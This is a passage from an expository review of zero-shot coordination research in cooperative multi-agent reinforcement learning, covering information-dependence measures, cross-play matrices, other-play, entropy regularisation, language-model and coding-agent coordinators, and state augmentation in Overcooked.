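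The blind agents' solution is harder to call a flaw. The game rewards accurate predictions, and agents can legitimately help their partners predict accurately by being predictable. When all four agents repeat the same actions, they have nothing hidden left to infer. As in the lever game, many arbitrary patterns are equally good, so the low scores with fixed partners are due at least as much to the partners not following the agents' convention as to the agents ignoring what they observe.

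The rules of the game were also the same in both experiments, and only the partners changed. One could equally well blame self-play, in which the first group of agents never had a partner worth observing, or an algorithm that does not favour either a policy that depends on familiar partners or one that doesn't. A designer could address the problem by changing the task, the training partners or the algorithm.

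The second group's success may also be narrow. The formula randomises where each partner starts in its cycle but leaves that partner's cycle length fixed. An agent could learn to identify where a partner is in a familiar cycle without being able to predict a partner with a different cycle length. Its policy would be grounded, because it depends on relevant observations, but could still fail off the usual trajectory.

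The argument about benchmarks is stronger when a task doesn't require the ability it was designed to test. Tessera and colleagues examined three established benchmarks. In two-player Hanabi, agents made heavy use of their observations, but memoryless agents scored almost as well as recurrent ones. Each player could see the whole discard pile, which reduces what there is to remember. In MABrax, where separate agents control the parts of one simulated robot's body, memoryless agents did better than recurrent ones, and even blind agents earned non-trivial returns on some robots. In SMACv2-style battles, recurrent agents did far better. All of these agents trained with IPPO and separate networks, so other algorithms might give different results.

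### Five measures of dependence

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues extended their earlier work to an audit of 37 scenarios. They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents with both IPPO and MAPPO, ten runs for each. They tested whether memory helps by subtracting the feed-forward score from the recurrent score for each matched pair of runs and checking whether the difference was reliably above zero.

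They also measured how the agents' behaviour depends on different kinds of information. In the formulas below, Aᵢ and Oᵢ are agent i's current action and observation, Mᵢ is its memory, and τᵢ is its record of observations and actions up to the previous step.

- Observation use, I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ), is how much an agent's current observation reveals about its action.
- History use, I(Mᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), is how much its memory adds to that.
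- Private information flow, I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), is how much agent i's information adds to a prediction of agent j's action, once everything j has seen and done is known.
- Same-step coupling, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's at the same moment, beyond what their current observations explain.
- Directed influence, (1/T) Σₜ I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), is how much agent i's past adds to a prediction of agent j's next action, given j's own past. The average runs over the T steps of an episode.

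Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the most uncertainty that could be removed, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For history use, for example, they divide by the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation is known.

Two invented teams show how the measures differ. In the timer team, Alice and Bob see nothing, but both count the steps and alternate between left and right together. In the copying team, Alice moves left or right at random, and Bob sees her last move and repeats it. The table gives the values for Bob's action in bits, pooled over all the steps of an episode. Where a measure involves both agents, i is Alice and j is Bob.

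| Measure | Timer team | Copying team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation use | 0 | 1 |
| History use | 1 | 0 |
| Private information flow | 0 | 0 |
| Same-step coupling | 1 | 0 |
| Directed influence | 0 | 1 |

Same-step coupling thus detects coordination by a shared timer, while directed influence detects Bob's response to Alice. This fits Tessera and colleagues' interpretation that strong same-step coupling can indicate a rigid convention.

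However, directed influence shows dependence, which need not be causal. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at each step, Alice sees its colour one step before Bob, and each presses the button matching the colour they see. Alice's past actions predict Bob's next action perfectly, even if Bob has never seen Alice. To test whether Alice influences Bob, an experimenter would have to change Alice's action while leaving the lamp alone.

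### What counts as a positive result

Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even when two quantities are independent. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a dependence as real if the original value was higher than the average after shuffling. For each scenario they took the highest value among the agents and then among the training set-ups, so a single positive result was enough for the scenario to count as showing dependence.

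This rule makes it hard to miss a dependence but easy to find one that isn't there. If noise alone puts a value above its baseline half the time, then across four independent set-ups at least one value will exceed its baseline with probability 1 − (½)⁴ = 15/16.

A deeper problem with private information flow is that in theory it should be zero for every team that acts without a central controller, as it is for both invented teams. Each agent chooses its action from its own history and current observation, plus at most some randomness of its own, so once its history and observation are known, a partner's information can't help predict its action. A positive value must therefore come from errors in the estimate, from randomness that the agents share, or from inputs missing from the recorded observations, such as a list of available actions. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates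 are biased, especially for long histories. If an estimate doesn't fully account for what Bob knows, anything Alice knows that overlaps with it will seem to add information. The measure may still roughly indicate how closely one agent's information is associated with another's actions, but it doesn't capture what its definition describes.

The same reasoning applies to coupling between actions at the same step when neither agent has a memory. If each action depends only on that agent's current observation, the two actions are independent given both observations. They can remain dependent only if the agents have some shared past, such as a common count of the steps.

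### Results across 37 scenarios

The table gives the number of scenarios in which Tessera and colleagues found each property. MPE is a family of small two-dimensional tasks that includes Simple Spread and Speaker Listener. OvercookedV2 is a redesigned kitchen benchmark that hides some information from each cook.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
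| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents' use of history exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved the score in only 16 (43 per cent), so agents often carry forward information that doesn't improve their score. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents can often succeed on popular benchmarks without the reasoning that Dec-POMDPs are supposed to require.

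That conclusion is safest where agents can see everything, as in the original Overcooked. Elsewhere, the lack of a benefit could also mean that the recurrent networks trained poorly. In 14 of the 21 scenarios where memory brought no reliable gain, the typical recurrent agent scored lower than its feed-forward counterpart, although a perfectly trained recurrent network could at least have matched it by ignoring its memory. Tessera and colleagues say that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of the recurrent networks in Hanabi, so whether memory could help there remains open.

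How much agents depend on information is also a poor guide to how much it helps them. In MPE's Simple Reference task, two agents use a wide communication channel to tell each other where to go. Agents used history less in this task than in the other two MPE tasks, but memory raised their score by 6.5 points, compared with 2.5 in Simple Spread, where agents used history most. The two scores are not on a common scale, but agents in Simple Reference clearly gained something from the little history they used.

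Directed influence was more common than same-step coupling, appearing in 30 scenarios against 24. Ten scenarios had directed influence without same-step coupling. In the original Overcooked kitchens, same-step coupling was more common, appearing in all five, while directed influence appeared in two. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to rigid conventions about where each agent stands. On the SMAX maps, same-step coupling appeared in four of the nine original battles but in none of the three with random starts. This is consistent with random starts making shared timers useless, but three maps are too few to confirm it.

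### Why would memory help where a timer is enough?

Memory helped on all nine of the original StarCraft maps in the audit. This seems to contradict the finding that agents can win on some of those maps when they observe only the timestep.

Part of the explanation is that the audit used SMAX, whose battles differ from SMAC's. Starting positions are still fixed, but Rutherford and colleagues designed the enemies in SMAX to search for the team's units, whereas in SMAC a unit that retreats may escape. SMAX also uses the real game's sight and attack ranges, leaves out some types of unit and calculates rewards differently. Because of these differences, an action sequence that wins in one version may fail in the other.

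The two tests also measure different things. The open-loop agents received the time step as an input. The observations that Rutherford and colleagues list for SMAX cover each visible unit's health, position, type, weapon cooldown and previous action, but not the time. A memoryless agent with these observations has no clock, but a recurrent agent can count steps. Memory could therefore help on a map because knowing the time step is useful there.

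The results on individual maps are compatible with this. Of the nine maps, memory helped most on the one with two stalkers and three zealots on each side, and next most on the one with three stalkers and five zealots. In SMAC, open-loop MAPPO had matched sighted agents on both. The benefit was less than a third as large on the three maps in the audit where open-loop agents had found no good policy. However, the benefit can also be small because a battle is too hard for agents to win often with or without memory, and agents may use memory to track enemies that have moved out of sight.

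Adding the time step to the memoryless agents' observations would help to separate these explanations. If the memoryless agents then performed as well as the recurrent agents, it would mean that the recurrent agents had used memory mainly to keep track of time.

### When ignoring observations helps

The agent in "Watch the Time" that follows the clock goes wrong if something holds it in place for a turn, but a faulty location sensor would not affect it because it ignores its sensors.

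Tessera and colleagues looked for this trade-off by adding random noise to the observations of frozen feed-forward agents in two MPE tasks. For a feature x with standard deviation σ, the agents received

x̂ = x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, (kσ)²),

where k ranged from 0 to 0.5. At k = 0.5, the variance of the noise is a quarter of that of the feature itself. As the noise increased, performance fell more in Simple Spread, where observation use was higher, than in Simple Reference.

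The result is consistent with the idea that relying less on observations protects a team from sensor noise, but it comes from only two tasks, which also differ in other ways. Agents in Simple Spread have to position themselves precisely and avoid collisions, so small errors may reduce performance more there even if both teams rely on their observations equally. A cleaner test would compare teams on the same task, some trained with a usable timer and others without one. The experimenter could add noise to the observations of both, then separately delay one agent by a step. Teams that follow the timer should be less affected by the noise but more affected by the delay.

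## Experiments that pair agents from separate training runs

Besides adding noise or delays, an experimenter can test a team by replacing one member with an agent that learned the same task in a separate training run. The rules stay the same, so if the replacement is equally skilled, a drop in score means that the team depended on something particular to the original partner.

### The cross-play matrix

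The experimenter trains the same algorithm several times with different random seeds, then tests every possible pairing of the resulting agents. The scores form a square table called the cross-play matrix. Scores for agents that trained together are on the diagonal, with those for agents from separate runs in the other cells.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used this matrix to measure how far agents overfit to their partners. In Laser Tag, one of their environments, two agents move around a grid and see only part of it. An agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the other back to a starting position. The table gives the two agents' combined score, averaged over 100 episodes, for five runs on a map called small2.

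| Player 1 from | Player 2 from run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run A | **30.7** | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Run B | 29.9 | **30.8** | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Run C | 14.6 | 12.9 | **30.3** | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| Run D | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | **30.6** | 26.2 |
| Run E | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | **29.8** |

The five diagonal cells have a mean D̄ of 30.44, and the other twenty have a mean Ō of 20.03. Lanctot and colleagues call the effect *joint-policy correlation* and measure it as the average proportional loss:

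R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄ = (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342.

An agent that meets a stranger can therefore expect to lose about 34 per cent of the score.

The loss is spread unevenly across the pairings. With partners from other runs, player 2 from run D averages 6.8, while player 1 from the same run averages 28.2. Player 2's four pairings account for 45 per cent of the total loss. Player 2 seems to have come to depend on player 1's habits. If run D had instead settled on a convention that clashed with the other runs' conventions, both players should have done badly. Players from runs A and B are almost interchangeable.

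Laser Tag is an imperfect test of teamwork because each player earns its own points. If an agent from a separate training run is good at dodging, it could lower the combined score without playing badly.

### Training against a mixture of partners

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy is to train each agent against a changing pool of policies instead of one partner. Their general method, policy-space response oracles, starts with a pool containing only a random policy and repeats three steps:

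1. Train a new policy for each player against policies drawn from the other player's pool.
2. Add the new policies to the pools.
3. Play the policies against one another and use the results to set how often each is drawn. Every policy keeps some minimum probability.

Training one policy after another is slow, so the experiments used Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once. Each level trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and below. The table compares ten levels of this method with independent training. In Gathering, agents collect apples, and in Pathfind, both agents earn a point when each has reached its destination.

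| Environment | Independent: own partner | Independent: stranger | Loss (%) | Mixture: own partner | Mixture: stranger | Loss (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5 |
| Laser Tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2 |
| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3 | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7 |
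| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2 | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

The losses for small3 don't match the averages beside them, which imply 61 and 13 per cent, but the improvement is large either way. Independent agents lost more on the larger maps, where each sees a smaller share of the grid. They lost almost nothing in Gathering and Pathfind, presumably because those games need little coordination, as Lanctot and colleagues suggest.

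The lane example shows why a mixture can help. If half the Alices in Bob's pool take the upper lane on green and the other half take it on purple, Bob has to remember the signal to earn the full reward, because he can't infer it from Alice's lane. This only works if the pool contains both kinds of Alice, so adding more policies with the same habit would not help.

Agents trained on mixtures scored lower with their own partners in four of the five environments. They also mixed policies of several levels during the test. When only the highest-level policy played, the losses on the three Laser Tag maps were 14.7, 27 and 11.8 per cent, so on the first two maps much of the benefit came from mixing during the test.

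### Other-play

When a game has interchangeable parts, an experimenter can create varied partners without training a pool. Hu and colleagues call their method *other-play*. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If φ is such a relabelling and Φ is the set of all of them, other-play looks for the joint policy that maximises

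J_OP(π) = E_φ∼Φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

Each agent thus has to do well with a partner that follows the same policy under a random relabelling.

If one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, a pair in self-play earns most by agreeing on one of the other nine. Under other-play, that choice earns only 1/9 (about 0.11) on average, because the relabelling can turn the partner's lever into any of the nine. The 0.9 lever has a different reward from the rest, so no symmetry can exchange it for another. Choosing it earns 0.9 every time, and two agents trained separately with other-play will both choose it.

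In Hanabi, the symmetries are the permutations of the five card colours. Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random permutation in every training episode, so one agent may see a card as red while the other sees it as blue. A private code such as "a yellow hint means discard your first card" then fails in training, because the partner may see the hint as any colour.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong Hanabi method at the time. In some versions, the agent also learned an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of its own cards is playable or can be discarded. Each method had twelve trained models, from four network designs with three seeds each. The maximum score in Hanabi is 25.

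| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores are nearly identical across the four methods, while cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Other-play removed many clashes over colours, but the auxiliary task, which does not change the colours, improved cross-play slightly more. Hu and colleagues attribute the task's effect to agents acting on grounded information about the cards, so arbitrary colour codes explain only part of the low cross-play scores.

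Other-play also doesn't prevent conventions that treat all colours alike. One SAD agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change this convention, but an unfamiliar partner has no way of knowing it.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of how well it would play with people.

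Other-play is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs the symmetries in advance. Hanabi's colour symmetries are easy to identify, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes finding an environment's symmetries as computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns approximate symmetries instead. Agents trained with eleven learned symmetries in Hanabi had an average other-play score of 23.59, and applying one of those symmetries to their policies lowered it only to 23.34. Even a complete list of symmetries may not be enough, because a game can have several incompatible other-play solutions.

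Cui and colleagues use k-level reasoning instead of symmetries. Each level learns to respond to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried both k-level reasoning and training a population of agents in Hanabi, but neither gave high cross-play scores. Cui and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

### How much randomness the training rewards

Much of the gap in Hanabi depends on α, the coefficient that sets the size of the entropy bonus usually included in PPO. The entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is highest when an agent chooses all its actions equally often. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) varied α in IPPO, then had the trained agents always take their most probable action. The table gives the agents' Hanabi scores for a low α of 0.01 and a high α of 0.05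 (0.08 for five players).

| Players | Low α: self-play | Low α: cross-play | High α: self-play | High α: cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the cross-play gap almost disappears, while the self-play score drops by 0.03 points. Standard training can therefore produce agents that are compatible with those from other training runs, without a list of symmetries or a pool of partners.

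Forkel and colleagues also prove a related result for policies stored as tables. In any Dec-POMDP, once α exceeds some finite threshold, following the exact policy gradient leads to the same joint policy from every starting point. That policy respects all the symmetries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it performs well.

Forkel and colleagues use a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, but the pair has no agreement about what the light means. She can also let Bob see the animal, at a penalty of 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Two strangers do best if Alice shows Bob the animal, which earns 7 in total. With a high enough α, separate runs learned to do this. When they raised the penalty to 8, showing the animal would still have earned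 2, but Alice learned to end the game.

This happens because the entropy bonus makes Bob unreliable during training. Suppose Bob always guesses, and is right with probability p after seeing the animal. Paying 3 is better than ending the game if 10(2p − 1) − 3 > 1, which means p > 0.7. At a price of 8, Bob has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. The ten agents in the lifting example likewise called off the lift because their partners explored too much.

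Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players must track what their partner knows, seems to be such a case. The gap closed only when α was so high that the agents could hardly learn. In Hanabi, memoryless networks needed a much higher α than recurrent ones before agents from separate runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees only its last observation has to rely on very specialised conventions to communicate at all.

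### Does standard training overfit to partners at all?

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) argue that IPPO generalises to new partners without special measures, at least in one environment. They used the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge, in which two drones chase moving targets and two observers spot targets for them. Each agent had its own network.

The comparison method, Rotating Policy Training, gives each agent three policies trained by different algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) and picks one at random for each episode. It trained for 9 million steps, compared with 3 million for IPPO, so that each policy got the same amount of training. A third method trained one PPO network for both drones and another for both observers. In the test with a new teammate, a policy trained with a variant of DQN replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode. The table gives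 mean rewards, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Usual teammates | One new teammate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared PPO | −4.20 (24.71) | 6.00 (35.93) |
| IPPO | 125.06 (141.62) | 129.38 (153.70) |
| Rotating Policy Training | 153.38 (157.39) | 174.52 (180.29) |

IPPO teams did no worse with the new teammate. LeRoy and Kolb think that independent learners avoid overfitting because their partners keep changing during training. Changing partners can't be enough to prevent overfitting, since Lanctot and colleagues' agents also had them, as well as separate networks, and still lost up to 72 per cent of their score when paired with agents from other training runs.

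A simpler explanation is that nearby drones automatically see any target an observer spots, so the observer and drones don't have to agree on a code. The targets also move unpredictably and starting positions vary, which makes a fixed routine less useful. The test was mild too, because three of the four agents still had two familiar teammates. Pairing IPPO agents from different seeds would have shown whether separate runs had learned compatible strategies, but LeRoy and Kolb did not do this.

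LeRoy and Kolb also conclude that rotating partners brought no significant benefit, because the standard deviations are large and overlap. But these standard deviations measure how much single episodes vary, and the uncertainty of a mean shrinks as the number of episodes grows. The 45-point difference between the two methods would be about 1.9 standard errors with 100 test episodes per method, and about 6 with 1,000. They don't report the number of test episodes, so their results don't settle whether rotation helped.

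### Language models with different "natural" conventions

Agents based on large language models can play a game they have never practised, given only a written description. They have no training partner to overfit to, but they can still choose incompatible conventions.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in nine simple games. The agents knew they would play with independently developed partners. One game was a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing Bob the animal reduces the reward by 5, leaving 5 in total. If Alice uses the light instead and they have a fifty-fifty chance of reading it the same way, their expected reward is zero.

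Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it natural for "light on" to mean a dog, so the pair failed. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither choice was better, but it still used the light. Pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed score of 5. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games, even when each played with a copy of itself.

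The models did worse when told that their partner was a copy. GPT-5.2's rate of paying to show the animal fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. It now turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write a complete program for both players in a single pass. These programs often relied on alphabetical order, which matches "cat" with "off" and "dog" with "on", or on some other ordering that another program reversed. They did well when one program controlled both players and much worse when a separately written program controlled each player.

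A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to pay for the reveal. The instruction reduced failures for Grok 4.1 Fast in six of the nine games and for GPT-5.2 in five. But in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played, the instructed agents kept choosing the safe option.

### Coding agents that can revise their programs

Newer models did much better when they could test their programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model a description of a game, tools for writing and running code, and two hours to produce a policy. The model had to maximise the score with independently written partners that it could not access while it worked. It could test its program in games with a copy of the program or, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, with substitute partners that it wrote. Each model had six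 runs, each in a fresh session with a differently worded prompt and no access to the other runs.

In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, IPPO scored 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 and 7.3. On the six OvercookedV2 layouts, cross-play scores ranged from −81 to 40 for agents trained with ordinary self-play and from 137 to 211 for GPT-6 Astra's programs. Programs written by different models also worked well together, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

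Results in Hanabi were more mixed. Chirra and colleagues tested policies by pairing them with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows a published set of conventions for human players. *Off-belief learning*, one of the methods in the table, trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random.

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With convention-following bot |
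| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPPO, low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The high-entropy IPPO agents play almost perfectly with one another but badly with both kinds of bot. The separate runs evidently learned the same way of playing, which the bots do not share. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat good cross-play between seeds as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unseen partners.

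The hybrid is a recurrent network trained by high-entropy IPPO, with an added incentive to choose the actions that a program written by GPT-6 Astra would choose. It combines the program's written human conventions with the network's far more extensive training.

Independent sessions of one language model are less independent than training runs with different random seeds, because they share the model's prior knowledge. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts, and no model could reconstruct one exactly. On two new layouts, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 81 in self-play and 66 and 77 in cross-play. IPPO scored 90 and 80 in self-play but 31 and 36 in cross-play. Memorised solutions can't explain these results, but a shared sense of what is sensible might, and people rely on something similar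 when they cooperate with strangers.

When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead of cooperation with strangers, the stronger models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

The failures that Hayler and colleagues reported are compatible with these successes. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them revise their programs, and their comparison suggests that revision is essential for consistently high cross-play scores. The games also differ. In the cat-and-dog game, Bob sees one signal and has to act on it. A longer game gives an agent time to notice that its partner isn't following the expected convention and to adapt, and Chirra and colleagues found programs that did this.

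### Finding the cause of a low cross-play score

Re-pairing can reveal that an agent depends on a particular partner, but a low score has several possible causes, of which poor training is the easiest to check. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that their shared PPO agents did badly with a new teammate partly because they had developed private conventions. But those agents scored below zero even with their usual teammates, so they had hardly learned the task.

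If both agents do well with their own partners, an experimenter can test whether their conventions clash by relabelling one of them. In Hanabi, this would mean trying all 120 colour permutations on one agent's policy and keeping the one with which the mixed pair scores highest. A large improvement, confirmed in new games, would mean that the two agents were using the same strategy with different colours. Little improvement would point to unfamiliar states or to a convention that doesn't depend on colour.

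To test whether unfamiliar states caused the mixed pair's low score, the experimenter could save positions from the pair's games and let each original team continue from them, as with the new StarCraft opponents. If the original teams recovered, the unfamiliar partner's behaviour would be the more likely cause. The agents would need memories consistent with the saved positions, which is difficult to arrange in a game like Hanabi.

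Agents from separate runs can score highly in cross-play even if they all rely on the same spurious cue. If every episode starts in the same way, teams trained with different seeds may all learn to follow the same timer. Agents from different teams would then work well together, but every pairing could fail if something delayed one agent by a step.

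## Experiments that train teams on a wider range of states

A low cross-play score can result from clashing conventions or unfamiliar states, but researchers often attribute it to conventions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle et al., 2026) treats a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that agents rely too much on arbitrary conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) counts two policies as compatible whenever they earn a high return together, a criterion that does not identify the cause of a low return.

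Gessler and colleagues tried to determine whether agents fail with unfamiliar partners because they encounter unfamiliar states or because their conventions clash. They trained agents in the states that unfamiliar partners create, but never with those partners. This training should remove the failures if unfamiliar states cause them, but help much less if clashing conventions do.

### A game that needs no convention

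Their starting point is the Button Game, a variant of the game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Here Alice presses one of N buttons, and each button controls two light bulbs. If she presses button a, the bulb that lights up is number

2a + p,

where p is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even number therefore always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, whichever button Alice chose. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Bob needs no agreement with Alice, because the number of the bulb gives the answer.

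Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play with independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions. Each pair succeeded together, but its members failed when matched with agents from other pairs, because each Bob had learned to respond only to the bulbs its own Alice lit up. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. That Bob saw every bulb lit during training and achieved a perfect score with all the trained Alices.

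Suppose there are ten buttons and each Alice always presses one particular button. A stranger's button matches the one Bob is used to a tenth of the time, which earns 10 points. Otherwise Bob can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so the expected score is 1, a tenth of the maximum. Strangers in the game of ten identical levers also earn a tenth of the maximum, but no amount of practice would let a player predict which lever a stranger will pull. In the Button Game, Bob only needs practice with every bulb.

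### Starting from strangers' positions

Gessler and colleagues then took the idea to the original Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten teams with PPO in ordinary self-play, and another ten with a procedure they call state augmentation:

1. Pair every policy with every other, let each pair play some episodes, and save every tenth state in a buffer.
2. Train each policy in self-play, starting every episode from a state picked at random from the buffer.
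3. Empty the buffer and return to step 1 with the updated policies, for ten rounds in all.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps. The agents in a team share one network, so an augmented agent may start a training episode in a state that two unfamiliar agents produced, but its training partner is always a copy of itself. In the final test, unlike the relay test with simulated robots, the agent acts alongside an unfamiliar partner.

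The original kitchens suit this method because a saved state contains all the information an agent could use. Both cooks see everything, and the networks in this experiment had no memory. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: stranger | Gap | Augmented: own partner | Augmented: stranger | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
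| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Ordinary teams had almost no gap in the first two kitchens, probably because those kitchens offer few good strategies. In the other three, some mixed pairs of ordinary agents failed almost completely. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks stand in separate parts of the kitchen and have to pass items to each other, some pairs averaged less than one delivery per game. No pair of augmented agents failed completely in any kitchen.

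### How much of the gap is a matter of coverage?

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the gap, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners. The strongest evidence is from the Forced Coordination layout, where the gap fell by 87 per cent. It fell by 58 per cent in Counter Circuit and by only 40 per cent in Coordination Ring.

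The gap between self-play and cross-play scores understates the improvement, however, because augmented teams also scored higher with their own partners, by 55 points in Coordination Ring and 21 in Counter Circuit. Augmentation doubled the cross-play score in Coordination Ring, bringing it within 16 points of ordinary teams' self-play score. The loss from playing with a stranger fell from 55 to 26 per cent of the self-play score in Coordination Ring, from 64 to 24 per cent in Counter Circuit and from 31 to 4 per cent in Forced Coordination.

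Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring may have nothing to do with strangers. Some augmented teams there discovered a faster routine worth about 300 points, while others still earned a little over 200. Suppose five teams earn 300 and five earn 214, which gives roughly the mean and spread that Gessler and colleagues report. Suppose also that a mixed pair works at the pace of its slower member. Two agents from different runs are both fast with probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, so the average cross-play score is

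2/9 × 300 + 7/9 × 214 ≈ 233,

compared with 257 in self-play. Unequal skill alone would produce a gap of 24 points, a third of the one observed.

The rise in self-play scores also makes the experiment harder to interpret. The varied starts gave the augmented agents experience with strangers' positions, but also helped some teams find better strategies, so the augmented agents may be better partners just because they are more skilled at cooking.

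A more serious problem is that the same ten teams supplied the starting states and took part in the test. Each agent had therefore practised in states created by the unfamiliar partners it would later face. An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner outside the experiment won't have had that preparation. Gessler and colleagues could have checked how much this mattered by training ten more teams that contributed nothing to the buffer and pairing the augmented agents with them.

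The shared buffer could have brought the teams' conventions closer together, although Gessler and colleagues argue that it couldn't because no two policies ever trained together. Suppose seven of ten teams circulate clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen. Saved positions in which both cooks face clockwise would then outnumber those in which both face anticlockwise. An anticlockwise team would have to begin many of its episodes by turning round, and might find it easier to switch to clockwise. This agreement between teams would narrow the gap even if none of them had become better at handling unfamiliar positions.

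Forkel and colleagues reduced the gap without exchanging states. In the same Overcooked kitchens, they raised the entropy coefficient, which sets the reward for randomness during training, as high as 0.50. Earlier work had used at most 0.1. Cross-play scores approached self-play scores as the coefficient rose, so the agents didn't need advance exposure to their test partners. But randomness takes agents into more states and also discourages arbitrary choices between equally good strategies, so this result supports both explanations.

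### Practising in many kitchens

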